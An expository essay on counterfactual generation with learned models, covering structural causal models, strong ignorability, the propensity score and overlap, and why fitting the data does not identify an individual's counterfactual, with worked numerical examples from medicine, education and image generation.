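# Counterfactual generation with learned models: the role of structural causal models and strong ignorability

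## What is a counterfactual, and what does it take to generate one?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as how a patient would feel today if she had taken the other drug, or what a photograph would show if its subject had smiled. The idea goes back to the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill, and over the past century statisticians and computer scientists have given it a mathematical form. Counterfactual generation uses a generative model, a neural network that learns a distribution from examples and then draws new examples from it, to produce the outcome, image or text that would have resulted from the altered circumstances.

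A patient's records show her response to the drug she took but not to the other drug, so a model has no examples of the missing response to learn from. It needs assumptions about how the recorded data arose, which researchers mostly take from either a structural causal model or strong ignorability. A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable comes about. Strong ignorability is a narrower condition requiring that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the treatment they received is unrelated to how they would have fared under either treatment, and that everyone had some chance of receiving each.

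### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions at the level of association, or seeing, are about what one observation reveals about another, written as the conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. For example, sales data alone can show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.

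Intervention, or doing, concerns the effect of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Old sales data are not enough to determine this, because the price may have doubled in the past for reasons that also affected demand. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" means that someone sets $x$ from outside instead of observing it at that value. A randomised experiment can estimate this quantity.

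Counterfactuals, or imagining, concern a case that has already happened. Suppose Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. A counterfactual question is what he would earn had he finished. The notation $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ is the probability of outcome $y$ had $X$ been $x$, when in fact it was $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$. A model that can answer questions at this level can also answer those at the other two, but the reverse is not true. Even a perfect experiment cannot show what Joe would have earned, because nobody can go back and have him finish his degree.

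Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet from a textbook by Peters and colleagues to distinguish the average effect of an action from what would have happened in one case under a different action. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Half of a population would win if everyone had to guess heads, and half would win if everyone had to guess tails, so the average winnings are 5,000 dollars either way and the average effect of the guess is zero. But because you lost with heads, the coin must have come up tails, so you would have won 10,000 dollars had you guessed tails.

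Both answers are right. They differ because the counterfactual uses your loss as evidence of how this particular coin landed. It also relies on the easily missed assumption that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you had said. This is hard to doubt for a coin. For a patient's unseen constitution or a photograph's unrecorded lighting, the answer depends mostly on the matching assumption, which is much harder to defend.

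### Structural causal models and potential outcomes

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, together with a probability distribution over some unobserved inputs. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Let $L$ be a person's education and motivation, $A$ whether the person enrols, and $Y$ later employment:

$$L := f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A := f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y := f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y).$$

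The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Each equation is a mechanism that turns a variable's direct causes and a noise term into the variable's value. The exogenous noise terms $\varepsilon$ stand for everything about the person that the named variables leave out. Many definitions also require the noise terms to be independent of one another, meaning that no hidden factor drives two of the variables at once. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) include this condition in their definition in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, while Wang and colleagues use a separate name for models that satisfy it.

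Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here $L \to A$, $L \to Y$ and $A \to Y$. When the noise terms are independent and no chain of arrows loops back on itself, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. This is the causal factorisation:

$$P(L, A, Y) = P(L)\,P(A \mid L)\,P(Y \mid L, A).$$

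Any distribution over three variables can take this form, in any order, by the ordinary rules of probability. The factorisation earns the word "causal" from a further claim about what an intervention does. Putting everyone on the programme replaces the equation for $A$ with the constant $A := 1$ and leaves the other two equations alone, so the factor $P(A \mid L)$ drops out and the rest stay:

$$P_{do(A=1)}(L, Y) = P(L)\,P(Y \mid L, A = 1).$$

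The share of people who would find work if everyone trained can differ from the share of actual trainees who do, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half the population is motivated, 80% of the motivated enrol in training against 20% of the rest, and among those who train, 70% of the motivated and 40% of the rest find work. Then 80% of trainees are motivated, and 64% of trainees find work. If everyone trained, only 55% would find work, because only half the population is motivated. A generative model fitted to the trainees' records would reproduce the 64%.

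The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is called autonomy or modularity, and it can be false. Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that changes how the patient behaves or how the clinic records the outcome. The equation for $Y$ then differs from the one reflected in the observational data.

The field's other vocabulary, potential outcomes, does not use structural equations. A potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the value a unit's outcome would take if its treatment were $a$, where a unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a person, a cell or an image. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974. In the training example, each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with training and $Y(0)$ without, and we observe only the one that matches the treatment they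 received. An SCM gives both through $Y(a) = f_Y(L, a, \varepsilon_Y)$, where $L$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ stay at the person's own values and only $a$ changes.

### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's three-step procedure uses that last formula to compute a counterfactual. The first step, abduction, infers the unit's exogenous noise from what was observed. The second, action, changes the treatment in the model. The third, prediction, recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise.

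Take a test score $Y$ and a variable $T$ that is 1 for pupils who receive tutoring and 0 for the rest, with

$$Y := 50 + 10\,T + U, \qquad U \sim N(0, 5^2),$$

so that the noise $U$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. One pupil had no tutoring and scored 47. Abduction solves $47 = 50 + 0 + U$ and finds $U = -3$. Action sets $T = 1$. Prediction gives $50 + 10 - 3 = 57$.

If every pupil had tutoring, the scores would follow a bell curve centred on 60 with standard deviation 5. This is the interventional distribution. It comes from drawing $U$ afresh from its distribution, whereas the counterfactual keeps this pupil's own value of $U$. Pawlowski and colleagues describe interventions as operating at the population level and a counterfactual as a query about a unit. A generator that had learned the interventional distribution perfectly would give the right distribution of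 scores for the school, but a tutored score drawn from it for this pupil would miss the counterfactual score of 57 by 5.8 points in root mean square.

In this example the noise is a single number because the equation can be solved for $U$, but often that isn't possible. Suppose the school records only pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50, and the pupil failed without tutoring. Abduction then shows only that $U$ was below 0. With tutoring she passes unless $U$ is below $-10$, and the chance of that, given that $U$ is below 0, is about 4.5%. The counterfactual is therefore a probability of about 95% that she would have passed, compared with about 98% for a pupil about whom nothing is known. In general, abduction returns a distribution over the noise, and how much that distribution narrows depends on what was observed.

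The procedure requires an SCM that describes how the data came about and noise that one can recover from it, as Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. They add a philosophical premise, that each individual's potential outcome is a fixed quantity. Someone who thinks the pupil's tutored score would have depended partly on fresh chance will not accept 57 as the answer, because on that view there is no single answer. The example also assumes its equation. A large experiment would confirm both bell curves but not show whether a pupil's $U$ is the same under each, so fitting the data does not settle an individual counterfactual.

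The difference matters for decisions. Wu and Wang describe ten patients with identical measured characteristics, for whom a treatment has an average benefit of 0.1. The average favours treating all ten, even if treatment would benefit five of them by 1 each and harm the other five by 0.8 each.

### Three targets, one word

Research on generative models uses "counterfactual" in at least three senses, so a reader who takes the word literally will often think a method attempts more than it does.

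In the broadest usage, a counterfactual describes a whole population under one treatment. For example, *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) generates celebrity photographs as they would look if everyone smiled. In the CelebA dataset, annotators labelled 65% of the smiling faces as female, against 58% of all faces, and 56% of the smiling faces wear lipstick, against 47% overall. A model trained only on the smiling photographs therefore generates too many women and too many faces with lipstick. *DoubleGen* corrects these proportions. Each output is a new smiling face drawn from the corrected population, not a particular person's portrait with the expression changed.

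Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, have the same kind of target but come closer to generating unit-level counterfactuals. Their model starts from real photographs of women, among whom blonde hair is over-represented, and alters them until the distribution of hair colour matches that of the full collection. Each output comes from one real photograph, but they reject reading it as that woman's counterfactual, because unit-level counterfactuals need assumptions about how outcomes under different treatments relate to each other, and no data can test those assumptions. They also note that in image generation their formula can be a useful target for fair representation, even where it does not describe the result of any real intervention.

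Other work narrows the population to people with given covariates, which are characteristics measured before treatment. In *GDR-learners*, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2025) take tumour size as the outcome, radiotherapy as the treatment, and age and sex among the covariates. They model the full distribution of tumour sizes for patients with given covariates. Much of the earlier work estimated only the average, but a clinician may care most about the chance of a bad result. *Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data* (2026) does something similar for patients followed over time. Each run of its model starts from new random noise and produces another "counterfactual trajectory", so the trajectories describe what could happen to patients with a given history.

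A counterfactual can also be the outcome of one observed unit, taking its actual result into account. *scCBGM* (2026), a method for editing measurements of gene activity in single cells, defines a counterfactual as what a cell's reading would have been if one variable had differed and everything else, including the latent background noise, had stayed fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition to text, where the counterfactual is how a sentence would have read if the model that wrote it had been modified and then drawn the same random numbers. Wu, Inouye and Xie (2025), in *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals*, study both the covariate-level distribution and the unit-level prediction. They warn in a footnote that some authors use "counterfactual" for outcomes predicted from covariates alone.

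| Target | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A whole population under one treatment | $P(Y(1))$ | Tumour sizes if every patient had radiotherapy |
| People with given covariates | $P(Y(1) \mid X = x)$ | Tumour sizes if every 60-year-old woman had radiotherapy |
| One observed unit | $P(Y(1) \mid X = x, A = 0, Y = y)$ | This woman's tumour had she had radiotherapy, given the size it reached without |

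The top two rows are interventional distributions, although many papers label them counterfactual. The bottom row is a unit-level counterfactual. Wu and Wang classify a question as interventional if the distribution of each potential outcome taken separately is enough to answer it, and as counterfactual in the strict sense if the answer depends on the joint distribution of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. By this test, the persuasion rate, the share of people who would act after seeing a message among those who would not have acted without it, is counterfactual even though it describes a group, because it depends on both potential outcomes of the same people.

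A unit-level counterfactual thus needs a pairing, a rule that matches each outcome under one treatment to the same unit's outcome under another. In the tutoring example, the rule is to hold $U$ fixed, which pairs 47 with 57 and 52 with 62. The pairing is identifiable if the assumptions and data together determine it. In general, a quantity is identifiable when every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the observed distribution gives the same value for it.

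### From random noise to data

Nearly all modern generative models draw random numbers, which look like exogenous noise, and transform them into data. They differ in the transformation, and the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) covers the main families.

- A variational autoencoder draws a short list of random numbers, the latent code, from a simple distribution such as a bell curve, and a network called the decoder turns the code into an image or other data point. A second network, the encoder, learns to go the other way and estimates which codes could have produced a given data point.
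- A normalising flow passes its random draw through an invertible function. Every data point then corresponds to exactly one noise value, which the model can compute by running the function backwards.
- A diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually buries data in noise. To generate, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps.
- Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity, using paths that run between random noise and real data points. Generation starts at a noise value and follows the learned velocities until it arrives at a data point.
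- An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. The noise is the set of random numbers behind those draws, for instance one number between 0 and 1 per token.

A generative model that also takes the covariates $x$ and the treatment $a$ as inputs has the form $y = g(z; x, a)$, where $z$ is the random draw. An SCM's equation for the outcome has the same form, with $U$ in place of $z$. Pawlowski and colleagues use this correspondence to build SCMs whose mechanisms are flows and variational autoencoders, so abduction means running the flow backwards or applying the encoder. Wu and colleagues encode an observed outcome under the treatment the person received and decode it under the other one. For language models, the Gumbel method infers random numbers that could have produced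 an existing sentence and reuses them to generate the counterfactual.

Training alone does not justify this reading of $z$. It fits the model's outputs to the distribution of the data, and a model can match that distribution well even if its $z$ has no stable connection to whatever made a particular pupil score 47.

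## What does strong ignorability assume, and what does it let a model learn?

Strong ignorability is a precise statement of the idea that treated patients resemble untreated patients with the same measured characteristics in every way that matters for the outcome. When it holds, an ordinary generative model trained on recorded outcomes can produce an interventional distribution, the distribution of outcomes under a treatment. The researcher does not have to know what the model's random draw corresponds to in the world.

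### The 1983 definition

The term comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, who treat causal inference as a missing-data problem, since one of each unit's two potential outcomes is always missing. In the notation used here, treatment is strongly ignorable given $X$ if

$$\big(Y(0), Y(1)\big) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid X \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 \ \text{ for all } x.$$

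The left-hand condition is independence, meaning that among patients with the same covariates, knowing who received the drug gives no information about how anyone would have fared with or without it. Treatment can still be related to the recorded outcome $Y$, since a drug that works will make treated patients recover more often. The right-hand condition is overlap, and the probability in it, $e(x) = P(A = 1 \mid X = x)$, is the propensity score.

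A randomised trial satisfies both conditions by design, because it assigns treatment at random and gives every patient some chance of each option. Outside trials, a doctor or the patient chooses the treatment, perhaps for reasons nobody recorded. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that researchers then usually do not know whether the independence holds.

The notation $Y(a)$ relies on two further assumptions, consistency and no interference. Consistency says that a unit's recorded outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received, $Y = Y(A)$. It fails when one label covers several different treatments. Wang and colleagues cite the "effect of obesity" on heart disease as an ill-defined treatment, because a person could lose weight by exercise, surgery or illness, and these need not have the same effect on the heart. No interference means that one unit's outcome does not depend on what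 other units receive. Vaccines violate this assumption, because my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated. Rosenbaum and Rubin make both assumptions under the name "stable unit-treatment value".

### One outcome at a time, or both together

The 1983 condition concerns the pair $(Y(0), Y(1))$ jointly. A weaker version requires only $Y(a) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid X$ for each $a$ separately.

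An artificial example shows that the weak condition can hold when the strong one fails. Suppose that patients have identical covariates, and that $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are independent, each with a 50% chance of recovery. A doctor somehow treats 80% of the patients for whom the drug makes no difference and 20% of those for whom it does. Half of the patients who would recover on the drug get it, as do half of those who would not, and the same is true if we group patients by $Y(0)$. Treatment is therefore independent of each outcome separately, which satisfies the weak condition. It still depends on the two outcomes together, which violates the strong condition, since anyone who knew both could predict the treatment with 80% accuracy.

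The failure does not affect the interventional distributions, which are 50% recovery under either treatment, but it does affect answers to questions about both outcomes at once. For example, 80% of treated patients who recovered would have recovered without the drug, compared with 50% of all patients who would recover on the drug.

The weak form is therefore enough for most purposes. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) takes this view, and its theory has no counterpart to the strong form because it never involves a joint distribution of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. The weak form also extends easily to treatments with many levels, such as doses, with one condition per dose. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (2025) credits that version to Hirano and Imbens in 2004.

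The word "strong" in "strong ignorability" has more than one meaning. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) uses it to mean that overlap is assumed in addition to independence, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to mean that treatment is independent of the pair of potential outcomes.

### From treated patients to everyone

The assumptions turn a quantity about hypothetical outcomes into one that recorded data can supply. For covariates with finitely many values:

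$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y(a) = y) &= \sum_x P(Y(a) = y \mid X = x)\,P(X = x) \\
&= \sum_x P(Y(a) = y \mid X = x, A = a)\,P(X = x) \\
&= \sum_x P(Y = y \mid X = x, A = a)\,P(X = x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line follows from ordinary probability, by splitting the population by covariates and averaging over the groups. Ignorability gives the middle line, since within a covariate group the patients who received $a$ have the same distribution of $Y(a)$ as the whole group. Overlap ensures that such patients exist. Consistency gives the bottom line by replacing $Y(a)$ with the recorded $Y$. The weak form of ignorability is enough for the whole derivation. The result is the adjustment formula, which epidemiologists used as "direct standardization" as early as 1844, according to Wang and colleagues.

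Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. With treatment, 50% of severe and 90% of mild patients recover.

| | Patients | Treated | Treated and recovered | Weight | Weighted treated | Weighted recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 200 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 250 |
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 90 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 450 |
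| All | 1,000 | 500 | 290 | | 1,000 | 700 |

A generator trained on the treated patients' outcomes would reproduce their recovery rate of 290 in 500, or 58%. That rate is accurate for the patients the doctors chose to treat, four fifths of whom were severely ill. If everyone received the drug, the recovery rate would be $0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 70\%$ by the adjustment formula.

The right-hand columns of the table also give 70%, this time by weighting the patients. Each treated patient counts $1/e(x)$ times, so a treated mild patient represents five mild patients, herself and four untreated ones. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (2026) describes the result as a pseudo-population in which treatment no longer depends on the measured covariates. Weighting multiplies each covariate group's contribution $P(x)\,P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, a)$ by $1/P(a \mid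 x)$, which cancels the middle factor and leaves the adjustment formula.

A generative model can use either route. In the first, the network takes $x$ and $a$ as inputs and fits $P(Y \mid X = x, A = a)$, which under the assumptions equals $P(Y(a) \mid X = x)$. Drawing $x$ from all the patients, and then $y$ from the model with $a = 1$, produces a population in which 70% recover. *A Generative Framework for Causal Estimation via Importance-Weighted Diffusion Distillation* (2025) starts from a diffusion model of this kind. In the second, the network is trained without $x$ as an input, using only the treated outcomes and weighting each one by $1/e(x)$.

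Weights have a different effect when the network takes $x$ as input. Wu and colleagues point out that if a conditional model is unlimited in flexibility, weights that depend only on covariates and treatment don't change its best fit, because they only change how much each group counts. A real network has limited capacity, so the weights affect which groups it fits most accurately. If only a tenth of patients with the same covariates received the drug, each treated patient counts ten times and each untreated patient about 1.1 times. A later section covers methods that combine an outcome model with a propensity model, which can be doubly robust.

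Neither route supplies the pairing that an individual counterfactual needs, a limit that Wu and colleagues state plainly for weighting.

### One number in place of many covariates

With two groups of patients the arithmetic is easy. With age, blood pressure and two hundred laboratory values, hardly any two patients match. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that matching on the propensity score is enough: if treatment is strongly ignorable given $X$, it is also strongly ignorable given $e(X)$ alone. The proof averages over the patients who share a score:

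$$
\begin{aligned}
P\big(A = 1 \mid Y(0), Y(1), e(X)\big) &= E\big[P(A = 1 \mid Y(0), Y(1), X) \,\big|\, Y(0), Y(1), e(X)\big] \\
&= E\big[e(X) \,\big|\, Y(0), Y(1), e(X)\big] = e(X).
\end{aligned}
$$

If ignorability holds given $X$, then among patients with the same propensity score, the chance of treatment does not depend on the potential outcomes. A frail 80-year-old and a 45-year-old heavy smoker may have little in common medically, but if each had a 30% chance of getting the drug, researchers can group them when estimating an average effect. Their outcomes may still differ, so a generator that conditions only on the score mixes them together and loses the detail that a distribution conditioned on $X$ is meant to provide.

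### What the data can check

In the hospital example, the 70% figure depends on the assumption that the 400 untreated mild patients would have recovered 90% of the time on the drug, as the 100 treated ones did. Suppose instead that doctors preferred to treat mild patients who looked robust, without recording it, and that only 70% of the untreated mild patients would have recovered on the drug. Then the figure for mild patients is $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 74\%$, and the figure for the whole hospital is 62%. The hospital's records would be identical in both cases, because they can't include how untreated patients would have done on the drug. Collecting records from more patients or training a better network would therefore not reveal which case is true.

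*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution of outcomes, ignorability with overlap cannot be relaxed if the data are to determine the average effect in every case. If a researcher also allows even one assignment rule in which, at some covariate value, the chance of treatment varies with the potential outcome while overlap still holds, then for some distribution of outcomes the data no longer determine the average effect. Going further requires assumptions about the outcomes or additional measurements, which is where work on hidden confounders begins.

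Overlap, by contrast, can be checked, because it involves only $A$ and $X$, and the records contain both. A researcher can estimate the propensity score and look for patients whose scores are near 0 or 1. Rosenbaum and Rubin noted that unless the covariates take only a few values, most combinations occur in the data with just one treatment, so the raw proportions of treated patients are nearly all 0 or 1. The researcher therefore needs a model to estimate the score, and the reliability of the check depends on that model.

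More covariates make overlap harder to satisfy. Researchers using observational data like to add covariates, because each one might account for an otherwise hidden reason for treatment and make ignorability more believable. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the added covariates also make treatment easier to predict. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each of two equally large treatment groups, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation, it lets us guess a patient's treatment correctly about 60% of the time. With a hundred independent measurements like this, we can guess correctly more than 99% of the time, and many patients have almost no chance of receiving the other treatment.

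Strict overlap requires every propensity to lie between $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. Analysts want this stronger condition because the propensity is in the denominator of the best achievable variance, so values near 0 or 1 can make an estimate arbitrarily noisy. D'Amour and colleagues show that, under strict overlap, the average gap between the two groups' covariate means has an upper limit that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ independent covariates. With $\eta = 0.1$ and half the patients treated, their formula allows an average gap of about 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.03 for 10,000, so with 10,000 covariates the groups must be almost as balanced on average as in a randomised trial.

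The limit need not shrink when covariates are strongly correlated, since a thousand measurements that all track one underlying trait carry roughly as much information about treatment as one measurement. If treatment depends on only a few of the covariates, the limit still applies, but strict overlap in those few guarantees strict overlap in the whole set. D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap, no classifier can predict treatment with accuracy above $1 - \eta$, which gives a quick test. If a classifier is 97% accurate on new patients, $\eta$ is at most 0.03.

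When overlap is poor, some patients get very large weights. A treated patient with a propensity of 0.02 counts fifty times, so one unusual recovery can shift the whole estimate. Overlap weighting reduces this problem by giving treated patients the weight $1 - e(x)$ and untreated patients $e(x)$, so that patients whose treatment status was nearly certain hardly count. This changes the question, because the estimate now mainly describes patients who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. Poor overlap is harder to notice with a conditional generator. If no severe patient over 80 ever received the drug, the network will still produce treated outcomes for such patients on request, and those outcomes reflect how it extrapolates from other patients.

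### Ignorability, graphs and equations

One way to argue for ignorability is with a causal graph. By the back-door criterion, a set of covariates is enough for the adjustment formula if it contains no effects of the treatment and blocks every back-door path, meaning every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. In the hospital example, the only such path is $A \leftarrow X \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ is severity, and adjusting for severity blocks it.

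An SCM with independent noise implies strong ignorability. Among patients with the same $X$, treatment varies only with its own noise $\varepsilon_A$, and the pair $(Y(0), Y(1))$ varies only with the outcome's noise $\varepsilon_Y$. If the noise terms are independent of each other and of $X$, then treatment and the pair are independent within each group. A causal graph without the equations supports a weaker conclusion. Thomas Richardson and James Robins developed single-world intervention graphs, which split the treatment into the value a person would naturally receive and the value someone imposes. Such a graph can show the weak form of ignorability but not the strong form, because no single graph contains both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$.

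Pearl objects that hardly anyone can judge ignorability without a graph. Nothing a doctor knows matches the claim that, given a list of covariates, the outcome a patient would have under the drug is independent of whether she takes it. Doctors know things like "sicker patients get the drug more often", which a graph represents as an arrow. He adds that analysts who work without graphs often wrongly assume that adjusting for another pre-treatment variable can only help.

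Suppose anxious people are more likely to seek a treatment and also sleep badly. Suppose too that an undiagnosed illness, unrelated to anxiety, disrupts sleep and slows recovery. Without adjustment, treated and untreated patients are comparable. Adjusting for poor sleep biases the comparison because, among bad sleepers, calm people are more likely to be ill, so illness is more common in the untreated group. This bias can be seen in the causal graph, where anxiety and illness both have arrows into sleep.

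The potential-outcomes side replies that a full system assumes far more than the question requires. Ignorability concerns the effect of one treatment on one outcome, while an SCM with independent noise makes assumptions about every variable in it. Wang and colleagues count the difference for three yes-or-no variables (a covariate, a treatment and an outcome). The covariate, the treatment a person would have received under each covariate value, and the outcome under each combination of covariate and treatment make seven yes-or-no quantities, whose joint distribution has $2^7 - 1 = 127$ free numbers. Weak ignorability leaves 123 of these, strong ignorability leaves 121, and independent noise leaves 19.

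Most of the 104 constraints beyond weak ignorability are claims that no experiment could test. In a hospital example, one of them is that whether a patient would have received the drug if she had been severely ill is independent of whether she would have recovered if she had been mildly ill. This can't be tested because no patient is both severely and mildly ill at the same time. The constraints are useful for some purposes, such as working out how much of a drug's effect bypasses an intermediate variable like blood pressure, but estimating the average effect doesn't require any of them.

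Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, argues on more practical grounds that the graph literature answers causal questions only for a researcher who can already supply the full causal graph, and that its examples are mostly toy models. Economists usually work with few variables and a few well-understood research designs. They also rely on assumptions that are hard to express in a graph, such as monotonicity, which could mean that an offer of training never makes anyone less likely to train. He accepts that graphs make some questions easier in models with many variables.

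I find the counting argument convincing. An SCM with independent noise is much more than we need to generate $P(Y(a))$. But the argument doesn't help an analyst choose covariates, which is the step where they are most likely to make a mistake.

 

### How the frameworks translate into each other

Pearl has called structural causal models (SCMs) and the potential outcomes framework equivalent, meaning that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other, though some philosophers dispute this. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) worked out when Pearl's claim is true. They start with only a list of units and their potential outcomes, which they call a Rubin causal model, and look for the conditions under which some SCM reproduces the probabilities of all those outcomes.

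Such an SCM exists exactly when the list can be extended to cover every variable under every intervention while obeying two rules, composition and reversibility. Under composition, forcing a variable to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. Consistency is the special case of composition with no prior intervention. Reversibility applies to feedback between two variables. If fixing $Z$ at $z$ makes $Y$ equal $y$, and fixing $Y$ at $y$ makes $Z$ equal $z$, then $Y$ equals $y$ when neither is fixed.

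Potential outcomes are therefore the more general language, since a list of them can break these rules, which every SCM obeys. Ibeling and Icard prove that every list that breaks them is a coarse description of a more detailed list that an SCM can represent. For example, suppose a woman takes 300 mg of aspirin and keeps her headache, though 600 mg would have cured it. If the data record only whether she took aspirin, the outcome listed for her under aspirin may be the 600 mg one, with no headache, even though she took aspirin and still has a headache. This violates consistency, which holds once the two doses are treated separately.

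Ibeling and Icard also found that a classic potential-outcomes result relies on a structural rule, composition. In trials where some people ignore their assignment, researchers estimate the drug's effect on those who comply by dividing the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on taking the drug. The usual justification is that nobody does the opposite of what they are told and that assignment affects the outcome only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard constructed a family of models that satisfy both conditions and agree on everything an experiment could measure. The ratio is 1/2 in all of them, but the true effect among compliers ranges from 1/2 to 3/4. To guarantee that the ratio equals the true effect, researchers must also assume that setting only whether a person takes the drug gives the same outcome as setting both that and their assignment. Composition supplies this assumption,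 which the original derivation treated as a matter of notation.

The SCMs in these theorems may have dependent noise, so translating a problem from one framework to the other does not establish ignorability. In the hospital example, choosing between 70% and 62% still depends on knowing how the doctors picked their patients.

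## Why does fitting the data not settle an individual counterfactual?

If we knew how the doctors chose which patients to treat, we could work out the hospital's recovery rate under universal treatment, but not what would have happened to a particular patient had their treatment been different. Models that differ in how they pair patients' potential outcomes with and without treatment can fit the same records, and even the same experimental data, equally well.

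### Two models that fit equally well

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a small example. A fair coin decides whether a unit receives a treatment $T$, and the noise $U$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two models have the same equation for treated units and different equations for untreated ones:

$$
\text{Model 1: } Y = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T = 1 \\ U - 1 & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases}
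\qquad
\text{Model 2: } Y = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } T = 1 \\ -U & \text{if } T = 0 \end{cases}
$$

In both models, treated outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and untreated outcomes between $-1$ and 0, so no dataset, however large, can distinguish them.

An untreated unit with $Y = -0.3$ has a different counterfactual outcome under treatment in each model. In Model 1, abduction solves $-0.3 = U - 1$, so $U = 0.7$ and the counterfactual is 0.7. In Model 2, it solves $-0.3 = -U$, so $U = 0.3$ and the counterfactual is 0.3. Over all untreated units, the two counterfactuals differ by 0.5 on average, half the width of the range of treated outcomes. Treatment raises the outcome by 1 on average in both models, but in Model 1 every unit gains exactly 1, while in Model 2 the gain is $2U$, which ranges from almost 0 to almost 2.

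The usual causal assumptions don't rule out either model. Both models have the same causal graph, $T \to Y$, with no hidden confounder. A coin assigns the treatment, so strong ignorability holds and every unit has a propensity score of 1/2. These assumptions identify the interventional distributions, on which the models agree. The models differ only in how they pair the outcomes. Model 1 pairs the lowest untreated outcome with the lowest treated one, while Model 2 pairs it with the highest.

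Many other pairings fit the data too. Suppose we add a constant to $U$ in Model 1's untreated equation and subtract 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. The untreated outcomes are still spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, but our unit's counterfactual can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on the constant we choose.

This is a problem for the deep structural causal models of Pawlowski and colleagues, which learn each mechanism by fitting the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. Models 1 and 2 fit that distribution equally well, so which of them the network learns, if either, depends on its architecture and the details of training.

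### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the example is typical. Informally, their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost any SCM, knowing all the answers at one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) does not determine the answers at a higher level.

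The precise theorem covers all SCMs without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The noise terms may depend on one another. Level $j$ collapses to a lower level $i$, relative to a true model $M^*$, if every SCM that agrees with $M^*$ on all questions at level $i$ also agrees with it on all questions at level $j$. Each group of SCMs with identical counterfactual answers corresponds to a point in a space whose coordinates are numbers between 0 and 1. The points at which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero, a generalization of zero length, area or volume to any number of dimensions.

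"Almost never" therefore means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse. In the same way, a dart thrown at a square has probability 0 of landing exactly on the diagonal, because the diagonal has no area even though it contains infinitely many points.

Experiments can sometimes settle an individual counterfactual. Let $X$ be a fair coin flip and let $Y$ copy $X$. Experiments then show that $Y$ is always 1 when we set $X$ to 1 and always 0 when we set it to 0, so there is only one way to pair the outcomes. But data cannot confirm that we are in such a case. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual inferences can be verified statistically, even with every conceivable experiment. In the copying example, no finite number of trials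 can rule out that $Y$ fails to copy $X$ once in a billion cases, whichever value we give $X$, and more than one pairing would then be possible.

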